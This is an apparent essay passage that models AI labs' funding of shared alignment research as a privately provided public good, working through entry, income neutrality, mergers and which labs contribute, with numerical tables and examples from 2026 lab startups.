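When a rival publishes a useful result, further alignment research is worth less to the lab, so it moves some compute from alignment to its products. The best product uses run out as it does this, so it stops before it has offset the rival's whole contribution. For the same reason, a lab that receives more chips puts some of them into alignment. *Public Goods*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, states more generally that both goods are normal if a contributor's utility is the sum of a benefit from private spending and a benefit from the public good, both with diminishing returns. If π(*x*) = 0.8 log *x* and *B*(*G*) = 0.2 log *G*, the lab makes the same choices as the Cobb–Douglas lab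 with *a* = 0.2.

Scarce talent has the same effect when people could do either kind of work. An engineer who is good at training large models can work on alignment or on the next product, and the lab has to choose. The model doesn't describe the time of a researcher who would quit if moved off alignment well, because the lab can't divide that time between the two.

The budget model also applies to a lab that can borrow freely if the people who control it want a lower risk of disaster for its own sake, as well as profit. They will then give up some profit to fund more research, and they can afford to give up more when the lab is doing well. In this case, *x* is profit.

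Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this form allows Anthropic's board to pursue its mission and the interests of people the company affects alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Being allowed to do this doesn't mean the board wants to. Experts interviewed in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, expected the real test to come when public benefit is costly.

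The people in control probably matter more than the legal form. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep largely running the company through a special share, and they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If some of that money went to alignment research that other labs could use, this would be an income effect, because richer founders would give more. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as downplaying the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It is hard to tell how much of that is the usual caution of a document written for investors.

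Economists have already applied the model to contributors other than consumers. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, list applications to military alliances, open-source software and global environmental problems. The model fits a country in an alliance fairly well, since the country has a limited tax base and other uses for the revenue. It fits a lab well when the lab is deciding how to use this year's chips, but poorly when the lab is deciding whether to pay for outside research grants from a large bank balance.

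The budget model is therefore more convincing for alignment work that needs a lot of compute, and over periods too short for a lab to get more. Over several years, a lab can order the chips it wants, so a purely profit-maximizing lab comes closer to Olson's case. In principle, unexpected extra compute would show which model fits a lab better. If a new data center opened early, a lab that had been short of compute would put some of the extra capacity into alignment research, while a lab that already had all the compute it could profitably use would not, unless its owners cared about more than profit.

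## Does another developer raise or lower alignment funding?

If the number of frontier labs doubles from five to ten, total alignment funding in the budget model might rise by 2% or fall by almost half, depending on where the new labs get their resources.

A new lab can enter with new resources, bringing its own money, compute and staff while the existing labs keep theirs. It can also divide a fixed pool, so that more labs share the same total resources, as when part of a company leaves to start a rival. Most real cases lie between these two extremes, but the extremes are easier to calculate.

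### Entry and division compared

When *n* identical labs have *w* units each, the formula for the total becomes

*G* = *a* × *nw* / (*a* + *n*(1 − *a*))

The table uses *a* = 0.2, so each lab again wants a fifth of its full income to go to alignment. Each lab has 20 units under entry, and the labs share 100 units equally under division.

| Labs | Entry: total | Entry: each lab gives | Entry: efficient total | Division: total | Division: each lab gives | Division: efficient total |
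|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 2.22 | 8 | 11.1 | 5.56 | 20 |
| 5 | 4.76 | 0.95 | 20 | 4.76 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 4.88 | 0.49 | 40 | 2.44 | 0.24 | 20 |

The two halves of the table agree at five labs because both then describe five labs with 20 units each.

However many labs enter, the total stays below 5. A contributor spends *G*(1 − *a*)/*a* on everything else, which is 4*G* here. If the total were 5, a lab with 20 units would want to spend all 20 on everything else and give nothing. One lab alone already funds 4, so further entry adds less than 1 unit to the total. *A New Approach to Group Structure, Burden Sharing* (McGuire and Shrestha, 2003) describes the same pattern for any group of identical members: as the group grows, each member's gift approaches zero, and the total approaches the amount that would make a member stop giving if outsiders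 provided it for free. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *n* gives *G* = *aw*/(*a*/*n* + 1 − *a*), which approaches *aw*/(1 − *a*), or 5, as *n* grows and *a*/*n* shrinks to zero.

When fixed resources are divided among more labs, total alignment funding approaches zero. With *n* labs, funding is *G* = 20/(0.2 + 0.8*n*). This is roughly 25/*n* when *n* is large, so doubling the number of labs cuts funding nearly in half. Funding falls because each lab has less to spend and stops giving at a lower total. A lab with 10 units stops giving once total funding reaches 2.5, so ten such labs can't raise the total above 2.5.

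In both cases, funding falls from 56% of the efficient level with two labs to 24% with five and 12% with ten, so Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short holds. Under entry, the gap widens because the efficient level rises from 4 to 40 while funding rises much less.

Entry adds so little because existing labs cut back. When five newcomers join five existing labs, the newcomers contribute a total of 2.44 units, but the existing labs reduce their total contribution from 4.76 to 2.44. About 95% of what the newcomers give replaces research that the existing labs would have funded. The existing labs are better off, since they have slightly more research to use and more to spend on their products.

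The same 100 units of new resources would raise alignment funding far more if they went to the existing labs. If each of the five doubled in size, funding would double too, from 4.76 to 9.52. Cornes and Hartley derive how much total funding changes with one more unit of resources when the number of identical contributors stays the same. With *a* = 0.2, it rises by 0.048 units for five labs and 0.024 for ten. So having more labs also means that alignment funding rises less when the industry later grows.

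### Why entry doesn't lower the total

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed within Olson's own framework that larger groups do not always provide a smaller absolute amount of a shared good, as Chamberlin read Olson to claim. An income effect can raise the total, because the contributions of others leave each member better off and the member spends part of that gain on the good. A congestion effect can lower it, because members may get less from the good when more people share it. Chamberlin found that the total rises with group size for inclusive goods, which newcomers can use without reducing anyone else's benefit, and falls for exclusive goods, whose benefits members have to divide.

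Chamberlin also pointed out that *The Logic of Collective Action* ignores income effects. In Olson's model, members cut their own contributions by one unit for every unit that others give, so a newcomer's gift to an inclusive good leaves the total unchanged. If members cut back by even slightly less, the total rises.

Martin McGuire's *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision* (1974) analyzes the same problem. Okuguchi's *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision* (1984) shows that, under a reasonable assumption about people's preferences, total provision in McGuire's model rises with the number of people, even when their preferences differ.

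Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, give a short proof that the total cannot fall when new members bring their own resources. It works by contradiction. Applied to labs, the steps are these:

1. Suppose that a new lab arrives and the total falls.
2. Every existing contributor now has less research to use. Since research and other spending are both normal goods, a lab that settles for less research also settles for less of everything else.
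3. Each existing lab has the same resources as before. If it spends less on everything else, it must be giving more to research.
4. So every existing contributor gives more, and neither the newcomer nor any other lab can give less than nothing. The total must have risen, which contradicts the first step.

The argument holds even if the labs differ in size and in how much they want alignment research. But the second step fails if the newcomer's arrival makes the research less valuable to the existing labs, and the third fails if the newcomer takes resources from them.

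The proof also allows total funding to stay the same. In McGuire and Shrestha's analysis, a newcomer that would give nothing at the existing total has no effect on anyone. Suppose one existing lab with 20 units wants a quarter of its full income to go to alignment, instead of the fifth that ordinary labs want. It would fund 5 units alone, the total at which an ordinary lab with 20 units stops giving. Any number of ordinary labs that size could then enter without adding to the total.

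Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the model, the fraction of members who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Charity plainly doesn't work this way, so Andreoni concluded that the model predicts charitable giving poorly and that people must have other motives. This objection is weaker for a handful of companies than for millions of donors, but it is a reason to put little trust in the model's predictions for very large groups.

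### When newcomers take part of the gain

The table assumed that new labs leave the others' stakes alone, whereas in Olson's arithmetic each lab's stake shrinks as labs are added.

The budget model can include this. With the preferences used here, the fraction *a*/(1 − *a*) measures how much a lab values research relative to its other spending. It is 1/4 when *a* = 0.2. Now let it shrink in proportion to the number of labs, so that it is 1/8 with two labs and 1/40 with ten. Each lab still brings 20 new units. The total becomes

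*G* = 20*n* / (1 + 4*n*²)

This gives a total of 4 units for one lab, 2.35 for two, 0.99 for five and 0.50 for ten. The total again falls as labs are added, as in Olson's result, even though ten labs together have ten times the resources of one.

The gain from entry was so small that a much weaker effect is enough to cancel it. Suppose that each doubling of the number of labs reduces the fraction by only 7%. The total then rises from 4 with one lab to 4.17 with two, but falls to 4.05 with five and 3.85 with ten. A new developer can therefore reduce alignment funding even if it takes only a little of its rivals' business.

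Stakes matter even more for labs that can raise as much capital as they want at a constant cost, because it then makes no difference whether a newcomer brings new money or takes money from its rivals. Total alignment funding stays the same if the stakes don't change and falls if they shrink.

AI labs compete hard for the same customers, so none is likely to welcome a strong new rival for the sake of its safety research. This rivalry shows that labs divide the gains from selling AI, but not that they share an exclusive good. A lab might resent a newcomer and still value protection from a catastrophe as much as before. Alignment research probably lies somewhere between inclusive and exclusive goods, and on these numbers a new developer lowers alignment funding unless the research is very close to the inclusive end.

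### When research gets more expensive for each lab

A larger group can sometimes provide more even if its members divide the whole benefit. Esteban and Ray model several groups that compete for a prize, such as a favorable government decision. A group's chance of winning equals its share of all the groups' effort, and outsiders get nothing from the prize. Members of the winning group divide part of the prize and enjoy the rest in common. Each additional unit of effort is harder for a member than the last.

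The result depends on how steeply a member's marginal cost rises with effort. Let α be the percentage by which it rises when effort rises by 1%. If α is above 1, larger groups are more likely to win even when members have to divide the entire prize. If α is lower, larger groups are still more likely to win as long as the undivided part of the prize makes up at least 1 − α of what each member receives. For example, if α is 0.6, the undivided part has to make up at least 40%.

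The same threshold appears in the square-root example from the second section, where five labs with equal stakes fund 100 units and ten fund only 25. That example assumed a constant cost of research. If the marginal cost to a lab of its *g*th unit is *g*^α instead, each lab's condition becomes

(1/*n*) × 50/√*G* = (*G*/*n*)^α

Solving for *G* gives a total proportional to *n* raised to the power (α − 1)/(α + ½). When α is zero, doubling the number of labs cuts the total by three quarters, as before. When α is 1, the number of labs doesn't matter. When α is 2, doubling the number of labs raises the total by 32%, because each existing lab drops only its most expensive research, while the new labs start with their cheapest.

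Esteban and Ray's contest model poorly describes labs doing alignment research, because no rival group is trying to stop them from succeeding and outsiders would share in the benefits of an aligned system. It would better fit labs lobbying together against a regulation. But in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, Pecorino and Temimi (2008) found that the argument still holds in an ordinary public-good setting, without a contest.

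Pecorino and Temimi then added a small fixed cost of taking part. With this cost, large groups again fail to provide the good if members have to divide enough of the benefit. Chamberlin had set fixed costs aside, arguing that a group's inability to meet them without cooperating doesn't depend on its size. Pecorino and Temimi's result suggests that size does matter when each new member reduces what the others get. An alignment team has fixed costs because it needs experienced leaders and tools for running experiments. A lab that wanted to contribute only 2% of its resources might decide that a team that small was not worth setting up.

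The result also applies to AI only if each lab has its own rising costs, so that a newcomer starts at the cheap end. Esteban and Ray suggest that costs might rise this way because people have limited time and can't borrow without limit. A lab with a fixed stock of chips is in a similar position. But if alignment research is expensive because few people can do it well, a new lab has to hire from the same few people as its rivals, which raises their costs and adds no cheap capacity.

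### When newcomers draw on existing labs

A new lab lowers total alignment funding if it takes more than a certain amount from the other labs. To find that amount in one case, we can add a sixth lab to five labs with 20 units each, with *a* = 0.2 and unchanged stakes.

When five labs spend a total of 4.76 units on alignment, each contributor spends four times that total, or 19.05 units, on everything else. A sixth contributor with the same preferences would want to spend that much too. Unless it adds at least 19.05 units to the industry's resources, the labs together have less left for alignment.

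Suppose the sixth lab also has 20 units of resources. If all 20 are new, total alignment funding rises from 4.76 to 4.80. If about one unit (5%) comes from the existing labs, funding stays at 4.76, and if more than that does, funding falls. It falls to 4.40 if half the units come from the existing labs and to 4.00 if all of them do.

A newcomer with fewer than 19.05 units of resources cannot increase alignment funding unless it cares more about alignment than the existing labs do. Otherwise, it gives nothing at the existing total. If it brings its own resources, alignment funding stays the same. If it takes some from the existing labs, alignment funding falls by 0.048 for each unit it takes.

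These figures apply to labs that compete for scarce resources but not for the gain from alignment. If the newcomer also reduces the other labs' stakes, the threshold is lower still, and even a lab that brought all its own resources could reduce total alignment funding.

### What recent labs brought with them

Investors have put large sums into new AI labs over the past year. Flapping Airplanes, which began in late 2025, had raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation by October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Mirendil launched in June 2026 with $200 million and raised another $1 billion in November (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times, reported a $1.2 billion first round for Discovery Loop, founded by Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist.

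Most of this capital was probably new to the industry. Venture capital firms such as Kleiner Perkins, Index and Lux led the rounds, and their money did not come from an existing lab's budget. Google is a partial exception because it invested in Mirendil while owning a rival, Google DeepMind.

Money from outside investors still doesn't add to the labs' total funding if they would otherwise have put it into an existing lab. But the largest labs don't seem to have lacked money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, more than a hundred times what Mirendil has raised. Anthropic seems very unlikely to have funded more alignment research if Mirendil's investors had bought its shares instead.

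However, a new company can take senior researchers away from existing labs. Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, co-led a team at Google DeepMind. Dean founded Discovery Loop with other former senior Google employees, and the company has hired 43 people. Experience at an existing lab is a large part of what such founders offer investors. The old lab can promote or train replacements, but this takes time, and the replacements may not be as good.

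Some founders come from universities rather than competing labs. In November 2026, the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin launched Noeri, which works on self-improving AI, with $110 million from investors including Menlo and Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). No existing lab lost its leaders, but universities also produce research that every lab can use, so professors who leave to run a company may still reduce the supply of public research.

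Researchers can also leave a lab without creating a new frontier developer. In July 2026, the OpenAI researcher Miles Wang was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company, according to Dina's *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (2026). In the model, a departure like this slightly reduces OpenAI's resources and leaves the number of labs unchanged. Alignment funding falls less than it would if Wang had started a rival of similar size to OpenAI, because no additional lab is free riding.

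Compute is the hardest of the three to classify. In the short run, a new lab mostly rents chips that another customer would have used. Nvidia, which designs many of those chips, has invested in Mirendil and Noeri, but that doesn't by itself increase the number available this year. Over a longer period, demand from new labs encourages suppliers to build more, so part of the labs' compute adds to the total supply. Flapping Airplanes may need less compute anyway, since it aims to train AI with less data and computing power.

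The three inputs therefore support different answers, but the scarce ones should count for more. New labs clearly bring capital, which the largest labs already have in abundance. They seem to take senior researchers and near-term compute, which labs are short of, largely from a common pool. The budget model is most convincing for these two inputs. For alignment research that needs many chips and experienced people, labs are probably better described as dividing a fixed pool over the next year or two. Over a longer period, new labs are more likely to add resources, as suppliers build data centers and more people learn the work.

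The startups of 2026 are still too small to change alignment funding much. Going by money alone, a company with $1.2 billion beside one with $131 billion corresponds to about 0.2 units in an example where the existing labs have 20 each. Even if the startup took all 0.2 units from its rivals, alignment funding would fall by only about 0.2%. This understates the effect of losing people as influential as Dean, but only a newcomer that grew to the size of the leading labs would change the total noticeably. It would need a great deal of revenue to grow that large, and the effect on its rivals' stakes would depend on whether it won their customers or found new ones.

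Everything so far assumes that the newcomer cares about alignment as much as the existing labs do. Suppose instead that a sixth lab takes all of its 20 units from the other five, but wants 30% of its full income to go to alignment while they want 20%. It would fund 6 units and the others would fund nothing, but the total would still be higher than the 4.76 units that the five labs funded before the split. So a breakaway lab can raise funding without bringing new resources, if the people who leave care enough about alignment.

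Anthropic may be an example, since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with a stated focus on safety. However, the calculation overstates the benefit of such a split because it holds the old labs' preferences fixed. A lab might become less concerned about alignment after losing the staff who cared most about it. The calculation also leaves out any tendency for an additional competitor to make the labs race harder. The more recent entrants don't look like safety-focused splits from existing labs. Noeri focuses on self-improving AI, Flapping Airplanes wants to make training more efficient, and Discovery Loop, though a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, aims to speed up scientific progress.

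## Does it matter how resources are divided among the labs?

Chips and researchers also move between existing labs. Rivals hire each other's staff, and a cloud company can promise next year's capacity to one lab instead of another. In the budget model, a small transfer of resources between two labs that both fund alignment research doesn't raise total alignment funding, even if the lab that gains the resources cares more about alignment.

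### The neutrality theorem

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that redistributing income among people who all give to a single public good doesn't change the total they give. Economists had assumed it would, because some people give away more of an extra dollar than others. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalized the result in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* and worked out what happens when a redistribution is large enough to change who gives.

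The proof takes a few lines. Let *x*ᵢ(*G*) be the amount that lab *i* wants to spend on everything else when total research is *G*. Because both goods are normal, this amount rises with *G*. A contributor gives whatever it has left:

*g*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ(*G*)

Now add this up over the *c* contributors, whose resources come to *W* in total:

*G* + *x*₁(*G*) + *x*₂(*G*) + … + *x*_c(*G*) = *W*

The left side rises with *G*, so only one value of *G* satisfies the equation. The labs' resources appear only as a sum. A transfer between contributors doesn't change that sum or anything on the left, so *G* stays the same. Each lab's other spending depends only on *G*, so it stays the same too. A lab that receives 5 units must therefore add all 5 to its alignment contribution.

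The recipient gives all 5 extra units to alignment, even though it wants only a fifth of its full income to go there, because the lab that lost 5 units now gives 5 less. The recipient has 5 more units of its own and 5 fewer from its rival, so its full income hasn't changed and neither has its preferred total.

The table shows this for two labs that have 100 units between them, with *a* = 0.2.

| Division | Larger lab gives | Smaller lab gives | Total | Larger lab's other spending | Smaller lab's other spending |
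|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 55/45 | 10.56 | 0.56 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 60/40 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 48 | 40 |
| 80/20 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 64 | 20 |

At 55/45, the larger lab pays for almost all the research and has nothing extra to show for its size. As de Meza, Itaya and Myles (1997) found in *In praise of inequality*, people who all contribute end up equally well off even when their incomes differ. (The result requires them to have the same preferences, as these two labs do.)

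At 60/40, neutrality fails. If the total were still 11.1, the smaller lab would want to spend 44.4 units on everything else, but it has only 40. It therefore gives nothing, and the larger lab gives a fifth of its 60 units, or 12. The total rises from there as resources become more concentrated. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the surprises of the 1986 paper that making incomes more equal can reduce the total. Here, going from 60/40 back to 50/50 reduces it from 12 to 11.1.

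Neutrality therefore holds only while no lab loses more than it was giving, so the less labs spend on shared alignment research, the smaller the transfers to which the theorem applies. In the 50/50 case, the limit is 5.56 units, or 11% of a lab's resources. If *a* were 0.02, each lab would give about half a unit and would stop contributing if it lost just over 1% of its resources.

Within that limit, the theorem holds even when labs differ in how much they care about alignment. In the earlier example, each lab has 50 units, and lab A wants 20% of its full income to go to alignment while lab B wants 22%. A gives 3.2 units and B gives 8.5, for a total of 11.7. If 3 units of resources move from A to B, A gives 0.2 and B gives 11.5, so the total is still 11.7.

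### Hiring, levies and cash

Suppose lab B hires engineers from lab A who could work on either products or alignment. In the model, A moves some of its remaining staff from alignment to products to fill the gap. B sees that A is publishing less, so B does more alignment research itself. B's response is harder to believe than A's, since B may take a year to notice what A has stopped doing.

The delay matters little. Before either lab reacts to the other, each changes its giving by its own fraction of what it gained or lost. If 3 units move from lab A (20%) to lab B (22%), A gives 0.60 less and B gives 0.66 more, so the total rises by 0.06 units and later drifts back. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* found in a laboratory experiment that the total stayed the same even though people adjusted their giving incompletely.

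When researchers who will work only on alignment move to another lab, their contribution moves with them. The total contribution stays the same without any adjustment if the new lab gives them as much compute and publishes as much of their research as the old one did. It falls if the new lab keeps their results secret.

A levy on the labs to pay for public alignment research, like a neutral transfer, doesn't change total funding unless it takes more than the labs were giving. If a government takes 5 units from each of the two 50-unit labs and spends all 10 on research, each lab cuts its own contribution from 5.56 units to 0.56, and the total is still 11.1. If the government takes 10 units from each, neither lab gives anything voluntarily, but the government funds 20 units, which is the efficient level.

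Moving money to or from a lab with free access to capital has no effect, however much moves. The amount such a lab spends on alignment research depends instead on its stake. In the square-root example, five labs with equal stakes together fund 100 units. If customers move from one lab to another and raise the second lab's stake from 20% to 25%, that lab alone funds 156.

Changing how resources are divided can also change the labs' stakes. A lab that gets more chips can serve more customers, so it has more to lose from a disaster that shuts down the industry. Suppose that in the two-lab example the value a lab puts on research, *a*/(1 − *a*), is proportional to its resources. Moving from 50/50 to 55/45 would then raise the total from 11.1 to 11.9, and the smaller lab would stop contributing. So the theorem applies better to a temporary shift in chips or staff than to one that changes the labs'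 market shares.

### Mergers and spin-offs

An acquisition differs from a large transfer between two contributors because it leaves only one contributor. In the equation above, each contributor keeps an amount *x*ᵢ(*G*) for its other spending. A merger removes one of these terms, so the same combined resources support a higher total of alignment funding. If the two 50-unit labs merged, the new lab would fund 20 units, up from the 11.1 they funded together. It would fund more because it would count the benefit to both halves of the company, while each old lab counted only its own.

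The merged lab would have less than 100 units to spend if the buyer paid the other lab's shareholders with cash it would otherwise have spent on chips or staff. Total alignment funding would still rise unless the payment used up more than 44 of the 100 units. Paying in shares instead would leave the merged lab with all 100.

Labs that stay out of a merger benefit the most from it. Suppose that two of five 20-unit labs merge. The new lab has 40 units and funds 8 units of research alone. The other three stop giving, because a lab with 20 units gives nothing once the total reaches 5. Funding rises from 4.76 to 8, but the merged lab has only 32 units left for everything else, whereas the two labs had 38.1 between them before merging. With these preferences, it would prefer to have 38.1 units and less research. Wanting to fund alignment would therefore not give these two labs a reason to merge,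 although they might have commercial reasons.

A spin-off reverses the effect. If one of the two 50-unit labs splits into halves of 25, neither half contributes anything, the other lab contributes 10 units, and the total falls from 11.1 to 10. If instead only 5 units leave one lab to form a company too small to contribute, the remaining contributors have 95 units between them, and the total falls to 10.6. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop would be an example of this smaller kind of spin-off if it publishes no alignment research.

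These calculations assume that a merger or a split doesn't change labs' preferences. But an acquired lab may have cared more about alignment than its new owner, whose preferences would probably prevail. If the merged 100-unit lab wanted only 10% of its resources to go to alignment, it would fund 10 units, less than the two separate labs did.

### Transfers that reach non-contributors

Neutrality does not apply to transfers involving a lab that contributes nothing. Moving resources from such a lab to a contributor raises total alignment spending, because the non-contributor has no alignment spending to cut. The total rises by 0.2 per unit transferred if the recipient is the only contributor, and by 0.11 if there are two. A transfer in the other direction lowers the total by the same amount. A transfer between two non-contributors leaves it unchanged, since neither was funding any research.

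This exception applies to AI companies. Small start-ups probably contribute no alignment research, so the total falls slightly when they recruit from labs that publish it.

Non-contributors can even gain by giving resources to a contributor. Faias and colleagues describe a case from Cornes and Todd Sandler in which two non-contributors each give a dollar to the only contributor. If both non-contributors value the resulting increase in the public good at more than a dollar, everyone is better off.

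For labs, the numbers are less encouraging. Suppose a 60-unit lab funds all 12 units of research and each of the other labs has 40 units. One more unit of research is worth about 0.83 units to each of them. If each gives 1 unit to the large lab, research rises by only 0.2 units per donor, so the donors gain only if there are more than six of them. If the donors were start-ups with 5 units each, to which research is worth far less, at least 87 would be needed. A lab that gave alone would lose, so the donors would need some way to act together.

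### Labs that do research at different costs

The theorem also assumes that a unit of research costs every contributor the same. Cornes and Hartley show that when costs differ, moving resources to the lab with the lower cost raises total research. A lab whose cost is *k* can buy 1/*k* units of research with one unit of resources, so the total rises whenever the recipient can buy more research with the transferred resources than the other lab could.

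The lab that gives up resources benefits too. Suppose that a unit of research takes 1 unit of resources at lab A and 0.9 at lab B, and each lab has 50 units of resources. Moving 2 units of resources from A to B raises total research from 11.73 to 11.75. A cuts its contribution by slightly more than the 2 units it lost, so it has more left to spend on its products, and it also has more research to use.

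Some labs can probably do alignment research at lower cost than others. Some experiments need a frontier model, and a lab with an established team can run the next experiment more cheaply than one that must first build a team. But a 10% cost advantage adds only about 0.012 units of research for each unit of resources that moves. The advantage may also come from the people who move rather than the lab. If B's best alignment researchers leave for A, A's costs may fall while B's rise.

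### Private benefits from a lab's own research

In the model, a lab doesn't care who pays for research, but real labs have reasons to care. A lab that runs an experiment itself learns things it wouldn't learn from a rival's paper, and it can apply the result to its own products first. It may also attract staff and customers who want to be associated with safety research. Economists call a public good impure when giving to it also brings the giver a private benefit.

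Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, analyzed donors who enjoy giving, a feeling economists call a warm glow. A commercial benefit from funding alignment research affects a lab's decision in the same way. Andreoni concluded that moving income from less altruistic to more altruistic people raises total donations. Here, "altruistic" describes someone who cares about the total amount of the good and not about their own part in providing it. Such a person may give less than someone who enjoys giving.

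For example, suppose labs A and B have 50 units each and the usual preferences, but B also gets a private benefit from its own contribution. (In symbols, B's utility is *x*^0.8 × *G*^0.2 × *g*^0.05.) B gives 11.4 units and A gives 0.9, for a total of 12.3. If 5 units of resources move from B to A, B cuts its contribution by only 3.0 because it is reluctant to give up the private benefit. A adds 3.4, so the total rises to 12.7. Moving resources to B instead would lower the total as long as A kept contributing, even though B gives far more.

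Of these exceptions, this one probably matters most for AI labs, because so much alignment research also improves the product of the lab that does it. It is harder to tell whether moving resources between real labs would raise or lower the total amount of alignment research. A lab that markets itself on safety probably gets a larger private benefit from publishing alignment research than a lab that doesn't, so giving it more of the industry's chips could reduce the total. But if the other lab wasn't contributing in the first place, the same transfer would raise the total. Which case applies depends on whether the other lab would publish less alignment research after losing the chips.

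The argument against a levy is also weaker when labs benefit privately from their own research. A lab that values its own program won't cut that program's budget by a full dollar for each dollar it has to pay toward public research. Andreoni found that public funding then displaces only part of private giving, so total funding rises.

### Prices, secrecy and separate research fields

Long and Shimomura (2007) showed in *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* that neutrality fails if contributors take into account how their own giving changes the relative prices of private goods. Large buyers can affect the prices they pay, and a few labs buy a large share of the most advanced chips and employ many of the most experienced researchers. These labs may well consider how their giving changes prices.

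In theory, price changes could raise or lower the total. Faias and colleagues report that, once prices can change, even a transfer from a non-contributor to a contributor may lower it. For AI labs, the effect is probably modest where alignment and product work use the same inputs. A lab that moves a thousand chips from one to the other still needs a thousand chips, so the price of chips should change little.

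Labs also know little about each other's resources. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) studies contributors who know their own income but only the probability distribution of everyone else's. It finds that taxing everyone at the same rate and returning the proceeds in equal payments can raise or lower total contributions, even if the same people keep contributing. This policy moves money between people, but it also makes each person's income less uncertain to the others, which can change how much people give on average.

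Suppose a lab expects its rival to give 10 units. With 50 units of its own, it gives 2. If it is equally likely to have 30 or 70 units, it gives either nothing or 6, which averages 3. An arrangement that guaranteed the lab 50 units, perhaps by pooling compute with other labs, would therefore reduce its expected contribution. In this example, the reduction occurs because a lab can't give less than nothing. Barbieri and Malueg show that the effect reverses when a lab's giving rises more and more slowly as its resources grow. Labs are secretive enough for this exception to apply, but nobody has measured which pattern describes them.

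Alignment research consists of several fields in which labs may specialize, but Warr noted that the original proof doesn't extend directly to two or more public goods. Later research that Faias and colleagues review found that neutrality can still hold if some contributors link the goods by contributing to more than one. Suppose one lab publishes only interpretability research, a second publishes only evaluations and a third publishes both. If resources move from the first lab to the second, the first cuts its interpretability research and the second adds evaluations. The third lab can then shift effort from evaluations to interpretability until both totals return to their original levels. Without a lab that works in both fields, the transfer would probably leave the industry with more evaluations and less interpretability research.

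## When labs are unequal, which of them pay?

In the budget model, the largest lab may pay for all the shared research while a rival three quarters its size pays for none, even when both care equally about alignment.

### The threshold for giving

When *a* = 0.2 and total research is *G*, a contributor wants to spend 4*G* on everything else, so a lab contributes only if it has more than 4*G* units of resources. For other preferences, Faias and colleagues show that the threshold is the full income at which a lab would choose *G*, minus *G*.

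The largest lab raises this threshold. If it were the only lab, it would spend a fifth of its resources on alignment research, and adding other labs can't bring total funding below that amount. The threshold is four times total funding, so it is at least 80% of the largest lab's resources. A lab with the same preferences as the largest therefore gives nothing if it has less than 80% of the largest lab's resources.

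The threshold is even closer to the leader's size if labs want little alignment research. In general it is at least 1 − *a* of the leader's resources, or 98% when *a* is 0.02. A real lab seems very unlikely to stop publishing alignment research because a rival was 3% larger. The prediction assumes that labs care only about the total and have no other reason to do the work themselves.

### Finding the contributors

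Bergstrom, Blume and Varian suggested finding the contributors by trial and error. You guess which labs contribute, solve for the total, and check that every lab in the set wants to give and no lab outside it does. This could be slow, because five labs can form 31 possible sets of contributors and ten labs can form 1,023. Andreoni and McGuire devised a quicker method that works even if every lab has different preferences.

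Their method uses the amount that others must provide to make a lab stop giving, which they call its "free rider inducing supply" and Cornes and Hartley call its dropout value. With *a* = 0.2, it is a quarter of the lab's resources. The method has two steps:

1. Rank the labs by dropout value. The lab with the highest one always contributes.
2. Go down the ranking. For each lab, calculate the resources that it and the labs above it would need to sustain a total equal to its dropout value. If they have less than that, the lab contributes. If they have that much or more, it gives nothing, and neither does any lab below it.

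The second step works because labs with enough resources would raise the total to the point where the lower-ranked lab stops giving. With these preferences, *k* contributors who together fund a total of *G* each spend 4*G* on everything else, so they need (4*k* + 1)*G* units between them.

Suppose five labs have 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units. Their dropout values are 10, 6.25, 3.75, 3 and 2. The largest lab contributes. To sustain a total of 6.25, the second lab's dropout value, the two largest labs would need 9 × 6.25, or 56.25 units. They have 65, so the second lab gives nothing, and neither do the three smaller ones. The largest lab provides all the funding, and *G* is a fifth of 40, or 8.

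In another example, five labs have 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16 units, and their dropout values are 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4. The two largest would need 49.5 units to sustain a total of 5.5, but they have only 46, so the second lab contributes. The three largest would need 65 units to sustain a total of 5, and they have 66, so the third lab gives nothing, though by a narrow margin. The two largest labs give 3.56 and 1.56 units, and *G* is 5.11.

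The ranking also shows when a newcomer will replace existing contributors. In the second example, a new lab with 20 units would change nothing, but one with 35 units would fund 7 units by itself. That is more than either existing contributor's dropout value, so both would stop giving.

### Inequality and the total

The table compares these examples with five equal labs. In each case the labs have 100 units in total, so the efficient total is always 20. The last column shows what would happen if the largest lab (or one of the equal labs) refused to give anything and the others adjusted.

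| Resources | Who gives | Total | Share of efficient level | Total if the largest lab refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | All five, 0.95 each | 4.76 | 24% | 4.71 |
| 24, 22, 20, 18, 16 | Two largest, 3.56 and 1.56 | 5.11 | 26% | 4.67 |
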